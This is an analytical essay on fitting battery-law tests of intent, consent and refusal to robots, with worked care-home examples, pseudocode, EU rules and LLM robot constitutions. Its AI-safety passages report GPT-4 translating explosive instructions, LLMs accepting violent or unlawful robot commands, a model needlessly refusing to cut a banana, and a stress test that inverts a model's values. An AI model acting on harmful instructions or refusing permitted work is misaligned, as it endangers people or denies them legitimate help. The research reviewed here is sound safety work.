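The inequality covers the case where the agent gets certain results whatever it does. If some alternative would then be at least as good as *a*, the agent chose *a* to get those results. The restriction to the smallest set excludes side effects, which would otherwise be counted as intended.

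In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep the inequality but apply it to particular outcomes in particular settings. A setting is one combination of the background conditions that the agent does not control. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends the payout but not the loss of the car, because he would still burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

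Some actions need several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore fix all three together. They leave out the charity's newsletter because the three benefits explain her choice without it.

Ward and colleagues also found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. In their example, a program recommends videos and earns a reward whenever someone watches. It earns the most when the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which happens occasionally, but its recommendations can't send her to sleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends her to fall asleep with the app running but doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the ordinary viewing but doesn't intend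 her to fall asleep. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from court decisions instead of philosophy. He draws up 12 requirements for a definition. For example, an intended result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from a great distance still intends to kill. Intent doesn't depend on success either, and it rests on what the agent itself foresees. His definitions come to this:

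```
Direct:     other actions were available,
            the agent can observe or infer result x,
            it foresees that a can cause x,
            and it aims at x, or another action was less likely to cause x

Means-end:  a causes x, and x is a necessary step
            towards something the agent directly intends

Oblique:    the agent intends y by doing a, and is almost certain
            that a will also cause x, or that x will follow if y happens
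```

The last clause covers a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may well fail, so the passengers' deaths are not almost certain when he plants it, but they are almost certain if it explodes, as his plan requires. Ashton concludes that the man obliquely intends the deaths, even if the bomb is a dud.

The definitions differ most on side effects like these. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave them out, as do Ward and colleagues, who say they define only direct intent. Battery law is closer to Ashton, because knowledge is enough to establish intent. A robot that used only the definition from Ward and colleagues would omit the knowledge half of the legal test.

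### Reaching across someone for a cup

A robot is clearing a table, and the last cup stands on the far side of a seated woman. On the direct path, its planner predicts a 97 per cent chance that its forearm will touch her. A detour round her chair has a 1 per cent chance. The robot scores 1 for fetching the cup and loses 0.02 for each second it takes, and nothing in its objective refers to contact:

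```
direct path    1 − 0.02 × 2 s  =  0.96
detour         1 − 0.02 × 5 s  =  0.90
do nothing                        0
```

The program can test for purpose by checking whether the robot would choose the same path if no contact followed. It would, because the scores don't change, so contact is not its purpose. But if the cup were missing, the direct path would score −0.04 and the robot would do nothing, so fetching the cup is its purpose.

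The test from Ward and colleagues gives the same answers, but it supposes that a result is guaranteed instead of removed. If the cup were certain to arrive anyway, doing nothing would score 1, beating 0.96, so the robot intends to fetch the cup. If the detour were certain to touch the woman in the same way, it would still score only 0.90, so the robot doesn't intend the contact.

The intentions that the definition assigns to the robot depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. If the detour is the only alternative, guaranteeing the cup adds nothing to it, because the detour fetches the cup anyway. The definition then implies that the robot intends to save 3 seconds but not to get the cup. Including "do nothing" among the alternatives avoids this odd result.

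Suppose the woman's arm is in the way and the robot plans to push it aside. Without contact, her arm would still block the direct path, so the robot would choose another. The push is therefore a means of getting the cup, and the robot intends it, just as Derouen intended the blast of gas.

For the original reach, the test for knowledge compares 97 per cent with a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the robot intends the contact; with 99 per cent, it doesn't. *Garratt v. Dailey* doesn't settle which is right, so the designer has to choose a figure and record it before the robot meets anyone. The definitions give these results:

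| Test | Does the robot intend to touch her? |
|---|---|
| Purpose in battery law | no |
| Knowledge in battery law | yes at 95%, no at 99% |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | no |
| Ward and colleagues | no |
| Ashton, direct intent | yes |
| Ashton, oblique intent | yes, if 97% is "almost certain" |

The result for direct intent is surprising because the robot has no interest in touching her. It follows from Ashton's "implicit aim" clause, which is met whenever the robot could have chosen an action less likely to cause the result. Even if the direct path had only a 5 per cent chance of contact, the robot would count as intending it, because the detour has a 1 per cent chance. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, although he admits that it might stop a very safe self-driving car from leaving its garage. I think the clause goes too far for battery, because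 it treats ordinary risks of contact as intent, and the court in *Garratt* excluded even very grave risks.

His oblique intent is more useful. Suppose a safety system stops the arm before it reaches the woman in 40 per cent of attempts, but the arm touches her in 99 per cent of the reaches that succeed. The overall chance of contact is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 per cent, which is below any plausible threshold. But if the robot gets the cup along this path, it will almost certainly touch her. The forecast should therefore assume that the movement succeeds. Otherwise an engineer could make a contact count as unintended by fitting a less reliable arm.

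The program should test for intent when the robot selects its path. Ashton warns that an algorithm might narrow its own future options to one, so that it has no choice when the harm occurs. For example, an arm moving too fast to stop has no alternative in the last tenth of a second before contact.

A finding of "no intent" is also no reason to go ahead. In court, it separates accidents from battery, but a designer wants to prevent both. If the planner subtracts a cost *c* for each contact, the robot takes the detour when:

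```
0.90 − 0.01·c  >  0.96 − 0.97·c        so   c > 0.0625
```

This delays the robot by about 3 seconds, which seems worthwhile to avoid pushing an arm across someone's face. The intent predicate is still useful for identifying the contacts that need consent. The robot can handle unintended contacts by keeping its distance, slowing down and limiting its force.

### When the robot has no goal or forecast to inspect

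The robot with the cup is unusually easy to examine because its planner stores a score and a probability. Many robots instead run a learned policy, a neural network that converts camera images into movements. An engineer can read every number in that network without finding one that represents a 97 per cent chance of contact.

In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge reminded the jury that nobody can take the top off a man's head and see his intent. Ashton thinks courts have an advantage with algorithms because experts can look inside them. But he acknowledges that some "model-free" learning methods may never explicitly predict the results of an action. If a robot made no prediction, a test for knowledge should return "unknown". Returning "did not know" would clear every contact such a robot makes, and would give companies a reason to prefer policies that don't make predictions.

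Ward and colleagues propose inferring intent from behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes what it does. If it does, that outcome was among its reasons for acting. The researchers prove that this test matches their definition of intent, which is based on the system's beliefs and goals, if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain something.

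Researchers applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The experimenters had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get them.

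Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that newer systems have since surpassed. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical attention. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

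A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence was supposed to fix one outcome, that the user knows how to make C-4, but it probably changed something else as well. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Applied mechanically, the method would still lead to the conclusion that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

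A robotics company could try the method on the cup example by running a simulation in which the arm can pass through the woman. If the robot still reaches across her, contact was probably not its purpose. If the movement changes, the reason may only be that the network was never trained on an arm passing through a person.

Simulation is better suited to testing knowledge. If the policy touches the woman in 970 of 1,000 simulated reaches, the true rate in that simulation is probably between about 96 and 98 per cent, which is above a threshold of 95. With 97 contacts in 100 reaches, the range is about 92 to 99 per cent, so the true rate could be below the threshold. Engineers can use these figures to predict what will happen, but the figures don't show that the policy itself "knew" anything, so they can't satisfy a test that depends on the actor's own beliefs.

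**Physical evidence** could replace intent, as Szabo proposed. Courts already rely on it, and in *Villa* the noise and the lowered hood counted for more than Derouen's testimony. For a robot, the evidence could include the path of the arm, whether it slowed before contact and whether it kept pushing afterwards. This needs no theory of intent in neural networks. However, an arm that pushes someone aside to reach a cup and an arm with a faulty brake may leave very similar traces. The company needs to distinguish them to know whether to add a rule or replace the brake.

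Courts know how to judge the intentions of the people who build and deploy the robot. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the law should hold such programs to objective standards and place responsibility on the people who design, deploy and use them. An objective standard might require reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

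English criminal law once tried a presumption of this kind for people. Under *DPP v Smith*, a defendant intended a result if it was the natural consequence of his action, even if he did not foresee it. Ashton reports that the law soon abandoned this rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. A presumption for robots could similarly blur the line between battery and negligence. That seems less troubling to me, because the line exists mainly to be fair to the person being punished, and nobody is proposing to punish the robot.

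Deciding what counts as reasonable is also difficult. Jurors know roughly what an ordinary person would notice, but not what an ordinary robot can detect. Ashton expects that courts would need experts to explain what a competent algorithm of the time could do.

Existing law already covers some of these people. Someone who deliberately uses a robot to hit a person is responsible in the same way as someone who uses a stick. When nobody planned the contact, responsibility depends on what people knew and when. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, nine months before the trades, because the software always gave the same output for the same input. This test is harder to apply to a learned policy,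 because its behaviour comes from training and no programmer chose the path across the woman's chair.

But somebody decided to put the robot in a dining room. An engineer who has seen the 970 contacts in 1,000 simulated reaches and approves the robot without changes has the knowledge that the policy lacks. Avoiding the simulation so that nobody finds out may not help the company in court, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The approval record should therefore include the contact rate, the threshold and the name of the person who accepted them.

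## Running the tests together while the robot acts

A robot's tests for injury, offence, consent and emergency can give conflicting results, and some take much longer than others. Comparing a force with a limit takes a few milliseconds, while asking someone a question takes seconds. The robot can run the slow tests while it plans a movement, but it has to repeat a few fast ones until the movement ends.

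### One decision procedure

A control step is one cycle in which the robot reads its sensors and adjusts its motors, often hundreds of times a second. The tests could divide the work like this:

| Test | When it runs | Can it block a movement alone? | If the result is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | planning and every control step | yes | pause and ask |
| Injury | planning, then force and speed at every control step | yes, unless consent or an emergency covers the harm | use the lowest limit or keep away |
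| Offence | planning | yes, with the same exceptions | ask |
| Consent | planning and just before contact | no, but it can permit one | ask |
| Emergency | planning, repeated as the danger changes | no, but it can permit one | treat as "no" and call a person |
| Intent | planning | no | record it |

In pseudocode:

```
decide(move):
    if refused(move):                                  return NO
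    if emergency(move) and no_time_to_ask:             return YES
    if consent(move) = yes:                            return YES
    if harmful(move) = yes or offensive(move) = yes:   return NO
    if harmful(move) = no and offensive(move) = no
       and everyday(move) = yes:                       return YES
    return UNKNOWN

before moving:
    take the gentlest useful move with decide(move) = YES
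    if there is none:  ask; offer help; call a person

at every control step:
    if she says "stop", pushes or pulls away:          refused = yes; make_safe
    if force, speed or place differs from the plan:    make_safe
    if a sensor or the consent record goes silent:     slow down; make_safe
```

The first line applies only to the kind of contact the person refused, so a casual remark doesn't block a rescue. The consent test comes before the harm test because a patient can agree to a painful stretch, so `consent(move)` has to cover the force as well as the body part. A language model might help judge whether contact is offensive, but only during planning, because it is too slow for the control loop.

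The right response to an "unknown" result depends on what the robot doesn't know. Slowing down helps if the robot is unsure where the person's arm is, but if it is unsure whether she wants to be touched, it has to ask her.

Sarathy and colleagues also require that a change in consent be able to suppress even a robot's automatic behaviour, such as approaching people, avoiding obstacles or turning its gaze. A programmer could easily miss this requirement. If a separate program handles those movements and never reads the consent record, the robot may follow a woman down the corridor after she has told it to go away.

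### A resident near the stairs

Edith is 84 and walks with a stick. A care-home robot sees her 4 metres from the top of a staircase, walking towards it at half a metre per second, so she will reach it in 8 seconds. The door to the lounge is next to the stairs, and she may be going there instead. The robot considers taking her forearm. With invented but plausible figures, its tests give:

| Test | Evidence | Probability | Result |
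|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | her face matches the record | 0.98 | Edith |
| Contact | the planned path ends at her forearm | 0.99 | yes |
| Injury | a surprise grip could unbalance her | 0.02 | unknown |
| Offence | a stranger's grip in a corridor, but to steady her | 0.10 | probably not |
| Refusal | none on her record | 0.98 | no |
| Recorded consent | she accepted an arm on the way to breakfast yesterday | 0.98 | doesn't cover this |
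| Willingness | posture and gaze | 0.80 | too uncertain |
| Everyday contact | a hand closing round her arm is restraint | 0.95 | no |
| Emergency | 0.4 that she takes the stairs × 0.01 that she falls | 0.004 | no |
| Capacity | a clinician's note that she decides where she walks | 0.98 | yes |

The procedure returns UNKNOWN. The chance of her falling is also higher if the robot grips her arm (2 per cent) than if it leaves her alone (0.4 per cent). The robot therefore tells her that the stairs are just ahead, asks whether she would like an arm, and holds out its forearm. It waits 3 seconds for an answer, which leaves 5 seconds before she reaches the top step. If she says yes, she takes the arm herself. If she says nothing, the robot asks once more, keeps its arm out and calls a carer, but it doesn't touch her.

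**If she says "leave me alone"**, `refused` becomes true for any help with walking. The robot lowers its arm, moves out of her way and tells a carer. She probably doesn't mean to refuse being caught if she trips, but staff should ask residents about this in advance and record the answer. The robot could rarely catch her anyway, because a fall takes about a second and the robot would have to stay within reach, against her request.

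**If she has dementia**, the figures change. Suppose a clinician has recorded that she cannot weigh the danger of stairs, and the robot estimates a 0.9 chance that she takes them and a 0.2 chance that she then falls, which makes the chance of a fall 18 per cent. The robot still speaks first, because it has time, and might invite her into the lounge. If she answers "leave me alone", the robot doesn't grip her and a carer has to decide, as would happen if Ruth resisted a wash.

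The carer may not arrive within 5 seconds. The estimated risk is 2 per cent if the robot grabs Edith and 18 per cent if it doesn't, but the 2 per cent assumes she doesn't resist. An 84-year-old struggling with a robot beside a staircase could easily be in more danger than one walking down it.

The robot could instead stand in front of the top step. Under the Mental Capacity Act, restricting someone's movement counts as restraint even if she doesn't resist. The Act protects a carer who restrains a person without capacity only if the carer reasonably believes restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if the response is proportionate. A likely fall downstairs could meet that standard, but the people responsible for Edith should decide this in advance in her care plan, because the robot would have only 5 seconds to decide. A gate on the stairs would be more dependable than any of these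 movements.

### Hearing a refusal in time

Suppose the robot reached for Edith's arm instead of offering its own. She can only refuse effectively if the robot hears her, understands her and stops before its hand arrives. If the hand starts at distance *d*, moves at speed *v* and brakes at deceleration *a*, and the brakes act *T* seconds after it starts to move, then:

```
v·T + v²/2a ≤ d
v_max = a·( √(T² + 2d/a) − T )
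```

Recent measurements suggest values for *T*. *OpenZilo* (2026), which presents a smart ring for interacting with robots, reports a test in which 10 people responded to cues to stop a robot, with 50 cues in each of two conditions. The median time from the cue until the robot stood still was 1.24 seconds in one condition and 2.18 seconds in the other. *Social Humanoid* (2026) reports a median delay of 0.31 seconds for a humanoid's software in its fastest mode, which could be relevant to how soon a robot reacts when someone pulls away. That robot does not actively regulate contact force, so a fast reaction would not make its touch gentle.

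The stop cues told people when to object. Edith has to work that out herself, and in the test of the mirror display by Wagmann and colleagues, young adults needed 2.29 seconds to read where a robot was about to touch. For a hand that starts 60 centimetres away and brakes at 2 metres per second squared:

| What has to happen first | *T* | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sees her pull away | 0.31 s | 1.05 m/s |
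| Stop cue, faster condition | 1.24 s | 0.44 m/s |
| Stop cue, slower condition | 2.18 s | 0.27 m/s |
| She reads where the hand is going, then the slower condition | 4.47 s | 0.13 m/s |

The stop-cue times already include the time the robot takes to stop, so adding a braking distance is slightly cautious. But the times are medians, meaning half the stops took at least that long, so a designer should work from the slower stops.

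At 0.13 metres per second, the hand takes 4.5 seconds to reach Edith. The force limits would let a typical arm approach a free hand ten times as fast, so giving her time to refuse limits the robot's speed far more than avoiding a bruise does. Asking and then reaching would take 7.5 of the 8 seconds. The robot can avoid most of the problem by holding out its arm, because Edith then controls the last 60 centimetres.

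How soon people object also depends on what the robot is doing. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) timed 33 people as they said "stop" to a robot that made mistakes. A display in the robot's eyes significantly affected the timing, but which step went wrong had a much larger effect. To object before a mistaken movement ends, a person has to understand the movement and notice that it doesn't fit the goal.

The robot then has to recognise the objection. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that is easier to stop than to start, which is sensible. It acts on an ordinary command only if the speaker finishes with "execute", but "stop" alone halts it until someone says "okay". It recognised "stop" in every trial, although only three people spoke to it.

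"Leave me alone" is harder for a robot to handle than "stop". *VITA-E* (2025) tested a robot that listens while it works. Its few failures came when the model didn't recognise a new instruction as a command to act, so the robot gave a spoken reply and carried on with the old task. If Edith said "leave me alone" to a care robot with that fault, it could apologise and still take hold of her arm.

Rules for polite conversation can be just as dangerous. The robot in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) always yields at once to "stop" or its own name, but it has to distinguish a short "no" from the murmurs of someone who is listening. If it has less than 2 seconds of speech left, it ignores the interruption and finishes. Two seconds is reasonable for finishing a sentence, but a robot's hand can reach someone's arm in that time.

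### When stopping is dangerous

If a robot is lifting a man out of bed and cuts power to its motors, it drops him. `make_safe` therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing:

| Situation | What `make_safe` does |
|---|---|
| The hand is approaching | stops, then backs away along the same path |
| The hand is resting on her arm | opens, then moves away slowly |
| She is leaning on the robot | keeps supporting her, asks her to take the rail, calls a carer |
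| She is off the ground | lowers her slowly to the nearest safe surface |

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end a hazardous process as quickly as possible, but "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. Machines that lift people or goods must not let them fall unexpectedly, even if the power fails. The regulation also allows an "operational stop", which leaves the motors powered as long as the machine monitors and maintains its position. An operational stop is the safer kind for a robot holding somebody up.

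Haklidir's framework for chains of robots has three outcomes: proceed, ask for consent again, or halt. These cases need a fourth, because a robot that is supporting someone may have to finish part of a movement before it can stop. Holding a woman for 3 seconds after she says "stop" is easier to justify than letting her fall, as long as the robot uses those seconds only to set her down.

Withdrawing from a touch can also go wrong. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) compared three withdrawal reflexes on a robot arm covered with ten pressure pads, which were read about 25 times a second. One reflex always made the same movement, another imitated human reflexes, and the third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people each tried all three.

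The fixed movement got the most votes for feeling safest, seven more than the next best, apparently because people could predict it. But in some postures, both the fixed and the humanlike reflex could move the touched pad towards the person. The third reflex avoided this, although people found it abrupt. The choice of reflex for a contact rule should depend on actual safety, which may mean using a smoother version of the third.

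After withdrawing, the arm returned to where it had been and resumed its task. That suits an accidental bump, but if Edith pushes the arm away because she doesn't want it, she would have to keep pushing. The program should therefore treat a push as a refusal until it has asked her. The reflex also ignored light pressure, so a frail person's push might be too weak to trigger it.

### Errors that add up

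The formula for battery has six conditions, and a wrongful contact is cleared if the tests miss any one of them. If each test misses its condition 2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 per cent, of wrongful contacts get through. If all the tests fail in the same situations, only 2 per cent do. The procedure for the stairs is somewhat safer than the formula because it can return YES in only three ways, none of which is that the robot didn't intend the contact.

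Correlated errors are often worse than independent ones. Suppose a microphone and a camera each miss 10 per cent of refusals. If their errors are independent, both miss the same refusal 1 per cent of the time. But a resident who has had a stroke may speak too quietly for the microphone and move too little for the camera. If all the misses come from such residents, the robot misses 10 per cent of refusals, including every refusal those residents make.

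Three of the entries in Edith's table are 0.98 because they all come from her record and depend on the same face match. Multiplying them gives 94 per cent, but this treats them as independent, as if the robot could have someone else's refusals but Edith's consent. The robot has either her record, with all three entries, or someone else's. It can check her identity once by using her name and seeing whether she corrects it, whereas three more tests on the same record would add no information.

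A hidden common cause can also distort an estimate of danger. Suppose the robot doesn't know who has dementia, and a fifth of the residents who approach the stairs do. With the figures for Edith, half of all residents who approach take the stairs, and the average chance of a fall is 4.8 per cent:

```
multiplying the averages:  0.50 × 0.048                            = 2.4%
counting each group:       0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2  +  0.8 × 0.4 × 0.01   ≈ 3.9%
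```

The product of the separate probabilities is too low because the residents most likely to take the stairs are also the most likely to fall on them. The designer should estimate each probability given the results of the earlier tests. The designer should also test the whole procedure on recorded situations, including rare ones, rather than rely only on a table of accuracies for the separate tests.

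### Ranking the law above clinical rules

A robot in a care home has to follow clinical and company rules as well as the law of battery. Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, in *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, propose a way to combine them for robots that help people recover at home. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and relations, such as "patient", "exercise" and "consent", that a program can reason about. They sort the rules into seven ranks:

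1. binding law
2. guidance from regulators
3. mandatory standards
4. recognised guidelines
5. the institution's policies
6. clinical protocols
7. rules for the device

A higher rule overrides a lower one, so a clinical protocol can't authorise what the law forbids. For each planned action, one program checks that the descriptions are consistent, for example that no action is both mandatory and prohibited. A second checks for the required evidence, such as consent that is still valid, and reports a violation or a warning if something is missing. A third determines whether to enable the action, enable it with precautions, or block it. The system also stores a graph of the rules that supported or defeated the plan.

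Only the second program infers a violation from missing information. This division suits consent, which also needs separate values for "unknown" and "no".

Borboni and colleagues worked through four scenarios about patients recovering from a stroke, using Italian rules. In one, the system blocks a balance exercise until it has evidence that a caregiver is present, the room is ready and someone has explained how to prevent falls. In another, it blocks a video session that the clinical protocol allows, because the patient has not consented to video. The researchers did not deploy the system or try it with users, and they expect that its checks may slow down as the number of sessions and devices grows.

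The design suits planning better than the control loop. It can block an exercise while someone fetches a document, but there is no time for that when Edith will reach the stairs in 8 seconds. The ranking also needs to change for robots that touch people. It puts device rules, including runtime safety limits, at the bottom, so a physiotherapy protocol could outrank a force limit unless the designer also enters that limit as a mandatory standard.

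### A log that a court can use

If Edith falls, a court may want to know why the robot let her walk on. If the robot holds her, a court may want to know why it didn't let go. A useful log would look something like this:

```
14:02:07.1  Edith (0.98); stairs 4.0 m; speed 0.5 m/s
14:02:07.2  grip forearm: refusal none, consent unknown, danger 0.004 → UNKNOWN
14:02:07.3  spoken offer of an arm; forearm held out
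14:02:10.1  refusal heard (0.93); audio clip 118 saved → NO
14:02:10.4  arm lowered; carer called
            software 4.2; thresholds file 17; care plan of 3 March
```

The audio clip matters because the other entries come from the software whose judgment is in dispute. If the speech recogniser mishears "no" as "go", the log will record valid consent. The robot could keep the last half minute of sound and video in temporary memory and save it only when a contact, a refusal or a fall occurs. This would avoid keeping a permanent recording of the residents' corridor. The log should include the contacts the robot considered and rejected, or nobody will be able to count its needless refusals.

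The EU's Machinery Regulation sets different periods for keeping such records. Robots whose behaviour can evolve and that work with varying autonomy must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years. Both are kept only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements.

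The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, gives an injured person three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation normally ends after ten years. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

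A company that deletes its decision data after exactly a year might argue that it has nothing left to disclose, but it would lose its best evidence that the robot behaved properly. Keeping the records of falls, injuries and complaints for ten years, and deleting the uneventful ones much sooner, would be better for both the company and the claimant. Compensation under the directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A resident whom the robot held against her will without injuring her would have to rely on other law.

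### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the date after this summer's amendments. Several of its requirements bear directly on the procedure:

- A robot with evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
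- Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A robot that relaxed its own threshold after a hundred welcome touches might break this rule.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.
- Manufacturers must address the risks of contact and the psychological stress of interacting with the machine.
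- Safety systems that use machine learning and can evolve must go through a stricter approval procedure.

Where relevant, a robot must also respond appropriately to people's words and gestures, and tell "operators" what it is going to do and why. The regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Edith does none of these, so the duty to explain may cover the carer who switches the robot on but not Edith, whose arm it is about to take. A designer should have the robot explain the movement to both.

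The rules also limit what "call a person" can mean. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area. Someone in a control room therefore can't use remote supervision to steer the robot's hand to Edith's elbow, so the home still needs a carer close enough to walk over.

As Haklidir points out, these duties concern safety, and nothing in the regulation requires a robot to check that a person has consented. A robot could meet every requirement and still take a woman's arm, gently and predictably, after she told it not to.

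The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list where that act's technical requirements no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

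## Having a language model apply the legal standard

The procedure Edith's robot follows works only if somebody has written a predicate for every fact that matters. Suppose the visitor who drops her keys in the hospital corridor has her left arm in a sling. The table for the shoulder tap has no row for slings, so the robot would treat the tap as harmless and might jar a broken collarbone. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could detect the sling even though nobody had listed it. The designer gives the model the legal rule in ordinary words and has it assess whether the planned contact would break that rule.

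Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a programmer can now put English rules straight into a model's prompt. They recount that in 2009 some roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

### From a written rule to a verdict

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a set of rules a robot constitution. For the tap, the model's input might look like this:

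```
Rules      1. Do not touch a person harmfully or offensively
              unless she consents or is in urgent danger. [...]
Image      corridor camera, 14:02
Situation  hospital robot; the woman ahead has dropped her keys
Action     tap her left shoulder once with an open hand
Question   Does this action violate the rules?
```

The model returns true or false, a reason, the rule number and a safer alternative, such as calling out to her. The robot's planner then drops or revises any action that violates the rules. The program can also use the probability the model gave to "true" as a violation score.

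In a live demonstration over a video call, the score was 0 per cent for cutting a banana with a knife and 92 per cent for using the knife on a hand. In another trial, the model refused to let anyone cut the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, but refusing to cut the banana was plainly needless.

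A company can also train a model to apply the rules. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, trained models on worked examples of reasoning about a particular robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it may lift. The trained models did better than all the leading general models in the comparison. But a lawyer can read and correct a rule in a prompt much more easily than one a model has learned in training.

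### Rules written from imagined accidents

Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their constitutions automatically. They started with an ordinary photo from a robot's camera. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. A merging step added the rule to the constitution only if it was new and didn't conflict with the existing rules.

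In an amending step, a model then looked for cases in which a rule gave the wrong result. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead. Judges also change rules in response to hard cases, but they hear two sides argue about something that happened, whereas the model both invents the case and decides it.

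One of the generated rules requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", which would stop it from pulling a worker out of a forklift's path. Another forbids assumptions about consent and tells the robot to seek people's explicit choices. Read literally, that rule rules out apparent and presumed consent, so the robot couldn't put a blanket back over a sleeping patient. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, and whoever reviews these rules should know the law of battery.

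To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark. Its questions come from edited photos, from injury reports by American emergency departments, and from ethical dilemmas, some of them out of science fiction. The score is the proportion of cases in which the model and human raters agree about whether an action is undesirable. The team tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Google has long since replaced. They also ran a stress test in which they deliberately reversed the model's own sense of good and bad:

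| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, the model with the longest constitution scored only about 4 points higher than the model without one. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the model without a constitution was given a different and vaguer question.

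The "Good Person" constitution is the closest in the table to the law's reasonable person standard. It did about as well as a rulebook the length of a short novel, since a 1-point difference is probably noise with 1,140 human labels. But it did far worse in the stress test, because a vague standard depends on the model's own values. Detailed rules protect against a model that judges badly, but they make the prompt slow to process and so long that few people will read all of it.

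### Testing for danger and testing for reasonableness

For the second version of the benchmark, Jindal and colleagues had five people label each scenario, then removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. That is sensible for a test of danger, since most people agree that a toddler shouldn't have a pill in his mouth. But lawsuits about offensive contact often concern cases on which people disagree. In the Alabama case about a supervisor who grabbed a worker's arm, the court left the question to a jury, and this filter might well have removed a scenario like it.

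A test of reasonableness could keep cases where people disagree and compare the model's score with the share of people who object. If 60 of 100 people find a grip on the arm offensive, the model should return about 0.6, and the robot should treat the answer as "unknown" and ask. A score of 0.98 would match the majority view but be much too high.

Models have also failed on cases that need no jury. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models on tasks for robots that deal with people. The models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, including some that involved consent. One such instruction was to take away a person's mobility aid. Pulling Edith's walking stick out of her hand could be battery even if the robot never touched her skin.

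### The newest models in control of a robot

In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to other software. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu report that it stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google's chart of safety results, as Utomo (2026) transcribes it in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, shows a large improvement over the version released in April:

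| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
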